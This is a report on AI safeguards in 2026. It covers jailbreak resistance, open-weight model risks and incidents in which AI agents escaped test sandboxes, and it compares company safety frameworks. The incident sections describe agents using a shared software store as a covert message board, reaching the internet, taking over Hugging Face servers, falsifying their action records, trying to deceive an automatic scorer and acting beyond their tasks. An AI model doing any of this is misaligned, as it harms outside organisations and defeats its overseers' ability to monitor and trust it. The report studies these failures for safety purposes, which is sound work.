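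Some developers search for jailbreaks on a much larger scale. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to one chip running for about 80 years, to look for universal jailbreaks. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. Its safety overview gives no success rate or comparison with other companies to support this claim, so the result cannot be added to FAR.AI's table. The table also leaves out newer models that SpaceXAI and Google have released since July.

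### Why some harms get more protection

Protection varies as much between subjects as between companies. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that AISI needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This difference can grow from one version of a model to the next. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but they found about as many as before or more in the other four areas.

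Some of this comes from companies' priorities. They build monitoring software for particular subjects, and it does not cover others. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should hire experts in conventional terrorism and treat it as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It warns that a major attack planned with AI could lead to the heavy regulation companies want to avoid.

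Tests of persuasion support the complaint that ordinary misuse gets less attention. In 2025 FAR.AI asked models to persuade simulated users on subjects such as radicalisation and incitement, and many leading models complied without any jailbreak, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and newer versions of their models made far fewer such attempts. When it repeated the test in February 2026, GPT and Claude models had improved but Gemini had become worse, according to *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, so a fix in one version of a model does not guarantee the same behaviour in the next.

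The other reason is that some subjects are harder to filter. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions for spreading a pathogen, so a broad filter inconveniences few users. But in computer security, an engineer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it both need to find its security holes, and they may send the same request. No filter can tell them apart from the words alone, so it has to either block both requests, which takes a useful tool away from defenders, or allow both, which helps the attacker.

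Companies therefore try to take the user into account. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities of GPT-5.6 for defenders it trusts. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high-risk. Such measures work only if the company knows enough about its users.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave trusted organisations Mythos, the version without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says that Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for security holes, which its safeguards should have prevented. On 12 June the US government barred non-citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new system for detecting jailbreaks, and FAR.AI's results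 date from about two weeks later.

The government treated the jailbreak as a matter of national security, while Anthropic called it "narrow" and said it gave no more help than other public models did. There was no agreed scale of severity to settle the disagreement, and Anthropic has since asked for an industry-wide one.

### Open-weight models

A company can suspend a closed model, as Anthropic did, because the model runs on the company's own servers. An open-weight model runs on other people's computers without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot fix weaknesses in downloaded copies. The only protection left is what the model learned, or was kept from learning, during training.

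Refusal training does not last long. Davies reports that AISI found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards, or to sharpen its harmful abilities, costs hundreds of dollars or a few thousand at most. Most people who want such a model don't need to retrain one themselves. Casper says that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, holds about 15,000 that other users have already altered with the aim of stopping all refusals.

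Filtering the training data is more promising. In its December 2025 report, AISI described early evidence that developers can prevent a model from learning harmful skills by removing certain sources, while preserving its harmless abilities. It was still unclear how precisely they could do this. As Casper points out, a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help with dangerous virology, so a developer who wants to remove the dangerous ability may have to give up some of the legitimate one. Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialist papers on pathogens with little effect on most users, but a model that has learned to write and repair software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

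Filtering protects the public only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open model does it, because an attacker can otherwise use an unfiltered model. The protections on closed models therefore delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind. In December 2025, AISI used other researchers' data to estimate the lag at four to eight months. In October 2026, Casper estimated it at about six months. By his estimate, an open model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could arrive around Christmas 2026.

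AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Software companies can use a closed model to find and repair security holes before attackers get an equally capable open one. A four-month lag may be long enough to repair widely used programs, but not the old, seldom-updated equipment in hospitals and power stations. The lag is an average across general abilities, so a particular dangerous skill may take more or less time to reach open models.

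### How secure the full set of layers can be

Casper, one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is much more positive about closed models. He also co-wrote a "pre-mortem" from Harvard's Belfer Center, a study in which researchers imagine a disaster and work out how it might come about. It covers AI-assisted terrorist attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

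He thinks a developer of a closed model can make it very, though not perfectly, secure by combining data filtering, refusal training, monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts. He says the best refusal training usually takes more than a million hours of computing to find weaknesses and train against them.

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this view, but Casper goes further when he says that "there is no known attack" on the complete set. AISI's automated technique and the June jailbreak of Fable 5 are reasons for caution, even if developers have since dealt with both. His argument that the layers together protect against persistent attackers is stronger, because an attacker who needs seven hours of attempts gives the developer that long to notice and close the account. A test that records only whether the model eventually answers doesn't measure this protection.

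According to Casper, the weak point is that companies use these measures unevenly. According to the study, a very large attack would probably involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open one. FAR.AI makes the same argument about attackers who try one model after another until one helps. This would matter less if only the best-protected models could help with a particular weapon, because their safeguards would hinder an attacker until a less careful developer or an open model caught up. Casper thinks that point may already be close. He sees credible risks of a major attack "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but is less certain about biology and chemistry, where researchers publish less and no major incident has yet occurred.

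## Incidents of 2026 in which safeguards failed

Red-teamers test whether safeguards can stop a person who wants a harmful answer, but in the most serious incidents of 2026, AI agents caused harm that nobody had asked for. The agents broke into the systems of outside organisations while developers were testing how well their models could hack. The best-documented case is a break-in at Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers each published an account of it.

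### The test and its barriers

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 95% of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

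Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI stated that no model had ever solved 198 of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Nobody had set impossible tasks on purpose, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw gives an attacker a way in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them spend six days on its premises.

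Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no approved way to contact agents in other sandboxes. Network controls blocked direct connections to the internet, and a security tool monitored the research systems for suspicious activity. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download approved copies from an internal store. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking requests.

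Two of the barriers looked separate but both depended on the store. All the agents could reach it, so they could use it to contact each other. It also had its own connection to the outside world, so a flaw in it could give them a route to the internet.

### Two months of warning signs

Agents had begun to misuse the store long before the attack. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it could not reach tried to access the internet through the store and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the store to reach the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

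On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day the security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They saw agents using the store to exchange messages and move around the network, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Staff then discovered the takeover, shut the store down, blocked the flaws they had found and built a replacement.

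Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt store. The repair had fixed particular vulnerabilities but had not changed what led the agents to look for them. The tasks were still impossible, and OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. Some staff had the information in May and June, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

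### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. Late on 8 July, one agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for ideas to the store, writing it as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Some agents recruited those with little budget left, persuading them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information.

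On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online and posted them on the board. The next morning, an agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data, and hundreds of agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having high-level control across several groups of servers. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared linked to hacking tests.

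About 700 agents took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that is at most 3.5% of those OpenAI started. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% joined it. The difference suggests that contact with other agents mattered a great deal, but does not prove it, because the agents that found the board were mostly those already looking for a way to cheat.

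### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped about a day and a half earlier, all at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was, and it could not tell which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe.

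OpenAI discovered its part in the attack while investigating a different problem. On 19 July its security tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents had again gained administrator rights. Staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Staff then told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the attack and had seen the address of OpenAI's file store in its own records. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

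The company therefore took nine days to link the break-in to its agents, but only one more day to announce it. Detection might have taken longer if the victim had not kept good records and published what it knew.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI and the outside researchers disagree about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI's report describes it as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators came to a similar view. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main purpose was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

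Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they hardly needed to steal answers. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for a way to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face to get round this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

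The remedy depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for answers, a developer could hide the answers better. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, a stricter scorer might give them more reason to attack it.

Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All of these were small trials, and the agents described the automatic scorer as the target in their written reasoning. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But people investigating an incident rely on the same records as the scorer, and more thorough falsification would be harder to detect.

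Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the evidence that the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to cause damage. However, many of them took part to help the others even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so a rule against such behaviour would not have given them any new information.

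### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site, but the site had no option for setting the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time directly and received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that such probing became more common as training went on. Agents also became more likely to share material with each other that they should have kept to themselves.

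OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions to coincide: impossible tasks, a model that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. There is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed, since unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join in.

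OpenAI also argues that its products are much safer than the test conditions. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software used in its products cut attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are reassuring for customers, though OpenAI produced them itself after the event. They are less reassuring about OpenAI's internal research, where staff handle the newest models, often without those protections.

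People who know the case well disagree about how much it matters. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Scoop* that some at OpenAI regard it as a one-off. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Other breaches and escapes

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). The first cases dated from April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models involved as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

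In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at a security company, describes tests in which models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation but could reach the internet. A model in that position has some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. That does not fully excuse its conduct, since Anthropic found biased reasoning behind it.

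OpenAI had a smaller incident on 20 September, after the first round of repairs. An agent in a training run used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until staff intervened.

| Incident | What the models did | What the setup allowed | Delay |
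|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI, July) | Defeated controls, shared stolen logins and took over servers | A shared software store with unknown flaws; impossible tasks | Nine days to link the attack to OpenAI's agents, after weeks of earlier signs |
| Three organisations (Anthropic, from April) | Broke into real systems; one model published a malicious package | An open route to the internet in tests meant to be closed | First cases in April, disclosure at the end of July |
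| Training run (OpenAI, September) | Left its sandbox and queried an outside chatbot | A configuration error | Detection within minutes, but allegedly two hours before anyone stopped it |

Fixing the setup would have prevented the harm in all three cases, which supports the view that they were ordinary engineering failures. But the models' behavior determined what happened once the setup left a path open. An agent that stopped and reported the open connection would have alerted people to the mistake instead of causing harm.

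Other companies' models have behaved in similar ways. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left a test and reached a real organisation's systems. Cross also reports that agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs when the UK AI Security Institute tested them on the live internet. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), which probably concerns the same tests, names Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies, not just OpenAI's research model, have improvised message boards.

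OpenAI's review of past activity has found more incidents. According to Mills, the company's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to break into other sites, including some belonging to the US government.

### The pauses and the new monitoring

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it later described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

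The September escape led OpenAI to again stop training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, left their sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. In the same period, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

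In the statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI added that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. Still, a company that attacks its own defences and publishes the failures has learned more than one that only fixes the most recent flaw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the resumed training runs have no internet access.

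The largest change since July is that OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. Before the attack, it mainly used this monitoring on its staff's coding agents. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should stop the run. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

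If California's account of the September run is right, OpenAI now detects an escape in minutes instead of days or weeks. But it took two hours to act on the warning, twice as long as the new procedure allows. In August the company was still building software to end a run automatically when staff do not respond.

METR and Redwood found further problems in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and published them on 22 October. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The monitoring also depends on models continuing to reveal their intentions in writing, and OpenAI's own tests suggest they are doing so less reliably.

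### What a count of incidents can show

A single incident can disprove a claim that a barrier will hold, or show that a kind of harm is possible. The Hugging Face attack, for example, showed that large groups of agents can cause harm by working together without permission. To estimate how often such incidents happen, researchers also need to know how many runs went well, and companies rarely publish that number.

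Mills reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total included failed attempts and deliberate red-teaming, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The sources also said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so the rate of incidents can't be calculated from the total alone. For example, 30,000 incidents would be one in ten tests if companies ran 300,000, but one in a thousand if they ran 30 million.

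AISI's tests do provide a rate of 10 runs out of 122, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate for that kind of test could reasonably lie between about 4% and 15%. These figures apply to agents doing security tasks with a live connection, and the risk is very different for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters.

Anthropic also publishes rates for some behaviours. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic had designed the tasks so that a model could solve them only by escaping, so the rate is a poor guide to how often the model would try to escape during ordinary work.

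Several of the worst incidents also occurred during tests with protections switched off. This makes them weak evidence about released products, as OpenAI rightly points out. But the companies need such tests to learn what a model can do, and they run them on models whose abilities they do not yet know. Safety then depends on the sandbox and the people monitoring the test.

Disclosure is also selective. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents in testing, but had publicly reported only 27. No court has tested these allegations, and not all of the 80 were successful attacks. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and argues, Inc. Russia reports, that every large developer faces the same risks and that the suit singles it out. If the risks are the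 same, a developer with few published incidents may only have looked less hard or reported less.

People can also blame AI for accidents it had nothing to do with. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligence was responsible. But the aviation failure followed the installation of a router, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

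### Incident reporting and what investigators could not learn

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, the organisations their agents attacked, or leaks. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but many of those cases never became public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

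The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

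The Hugging Face investigation fell short of that standard. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI's account of these matters therefore rests largely on its own evidence.

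OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they marked. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They acknowledged that, in making some judgment calls, they had considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again, but they stood by their findings.

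Another obstacle was that no person could read all the evidence in six days. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

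They could not rule out more skilful falsification of the records, or changes that agents made after 13 July, when the agreed period ended. Agents later gained control of the systems that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July.

In November, OpenAI announced a pilot that addresses some of these gaps. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI will give the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, unfinished versions, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, including attempts to hide unwanted behaviour. However, it can examine only the models and training periods it has agreed with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

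## Company safety frameworks compared with practice in aviation and nuclear power

OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for managing severe risks well before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, these and other companies promised to write such plans, known as frontier safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of their commitments are voluntary, so their value depends on how clearly each company has written them and whether it keeps them when that is expensive.

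### One commitment, from threat to release

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a useful example because the company had to apply every step of it to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

The rule addresses the risk that AI could let many more people carry out serious cyberattacks. Most large programs contain security holes that nobody has found yet. Finding one and writing an "exploit", code that takes advantage of it, requires rare skill, which limits how many people can attack a bank or a power grid. A model that did this work alone would remove that limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers harm on this scale, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

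The next step is to set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
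- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI then tested Astra against this definition, and *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that, when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

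When a model reaches a threshold, the "then" part of the commitment applies. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

| Step | What the framework required | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
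|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Compare the model with the Critical definition | Announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, and on 1 September that Astra met the definition |
| Development | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls; paused some training for two weeks; held a large run for a later version until 28 August |
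| Release | The same standard for released models | Trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests, monitored its reasoning and actions, and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers |
| Decision | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Judged the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and began the release on 3 September |

OpenAI followed most of this procedure, despite some drawbacks. The company announced its suspicion about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one day after forming it and before testing was finished. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits on access also stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their own systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing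 overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. The company can reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that its safeguards were sufficient by the time it did. But if the duty to halt begins only at confirmation, a company can avoid halting by delaying confirmation until its safeguards are ready.

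The larger difficulty is that outsiders cannot tell what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes even the 2025 revision's High standard as very vague. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI had described its security measures for High models in detail, but not those for Critical ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework. In the same weeks, it was applying the framework to its first Critical model.

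OpenAI's figures show that Astra improved on Sol, but not whether the improvement was enough. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, and the announcement gives no rate for all the safeguards combined. In another evaluation, OpenAI gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not state how many tests it ran, so readers cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. The UK AI Security Institute later found unrequested supply-chain attacks by Astra in a different setting, so the zero rate did not hold there.

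### How three companies' rules differ

The Dukakis Institute, an advocacy group, points out that OpenAI both defines "Critical" and decides when a model has reached it, so nobody outside the company can tell how the label compares with another company's. The Institute has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes its own registry of AI capabilities, but a comparison of the frameworks supports the conclusion. The table is based on the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, with Anthropic's later change added.

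| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (version 2.2, May 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical in each tracked field | Thresholds that trigger stricter standards, called AI Safety Levels (ASL) | Usually one "Critical Capability Level" for each kind of danger |
| Measures against misuse | A list of possible safeguards for High models | Detailed for ASL-2, general aims for ASL-3, none for ASL-4 | Measures the company "may include" |
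| Security against theft of the model | Detailed for High only | Detailed for ASL-2, general aims for ASL-3 | Refers to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND |
| If safeguards fall short | Halt development at Critical; no promise to withdraw a released model | Pause training; withdraw a model as a last resort. Version 3 (February 2026) removed the promise to pause alone | No clear, binding promise to halt |
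| Who decides | Leadership; a board committee can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

Some thresholds are precise enough for an outsider to check. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its own threshold, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. METR estimates that scores at Anthropic have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That is close to the doubling in Google DeepMind's earlier example, although the baselines differ, but the new wording is too vague to determine whether it would qualify.

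All three companies also allow themselves to consider what rivals do. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because its own release would then add little risk. That can be true of a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all, and each release makes the next look acceptable.

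### Scores for 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

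| Framework | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
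| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. In governance, it would score 55 percentage points above the median. Board risk committees, risk officers and internal audits have existed in other industries for decades, but most AI companies have not adopted them, or at least have not included them in their frameworks. In risk analysis, even the imaginary company scores only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods. Companies could close much of the governance gap quickly, but improving risk analysis needs research.

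The weakest scores concern matters on which much of the rest depends:

- **Unknown hazards.** No company scored above 10% for a process to find new kinds of risk before release. Most frameworks cover two to four fixed fields, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- **Acceptable risk.** No company states how likely a harm of a given size may be. xAI comes closest on size, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but gives no probability.
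- **Measured safeguards.** No company sets a number that its safeguards must reach, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against a model that escapes its developer's control is 6%.
- **Independent findings.** Every company scored zero for a promise to let outside evaluators report their results without interference.

Stelling and colleagues graded published commitments, so an overall score of 18% does not mean that a company has removed 18% of the risk. A company that promises much can score well even if it does little, and good internal practice earns no credit unless the published framework describes it. They also checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. They call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and consider low scores natural in such a young field. SaferAI helped write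 the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Malcolm Murray, the second author, also led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies have a mixed record of keeping their safety commitments. Six companies that promised a framework in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that reports test results, although it had committed to sharing those results. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, dropped those thresholds and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

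Companies can also comply with their own safety frameworks by narrowing what the frameworks cover. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The 2025 revision dropped persuasion on the grounds that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, according to Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show compliance with new laws in California and the EU, and this one included a similar category, harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). There is little sign that the danger had gone away in the meantime.

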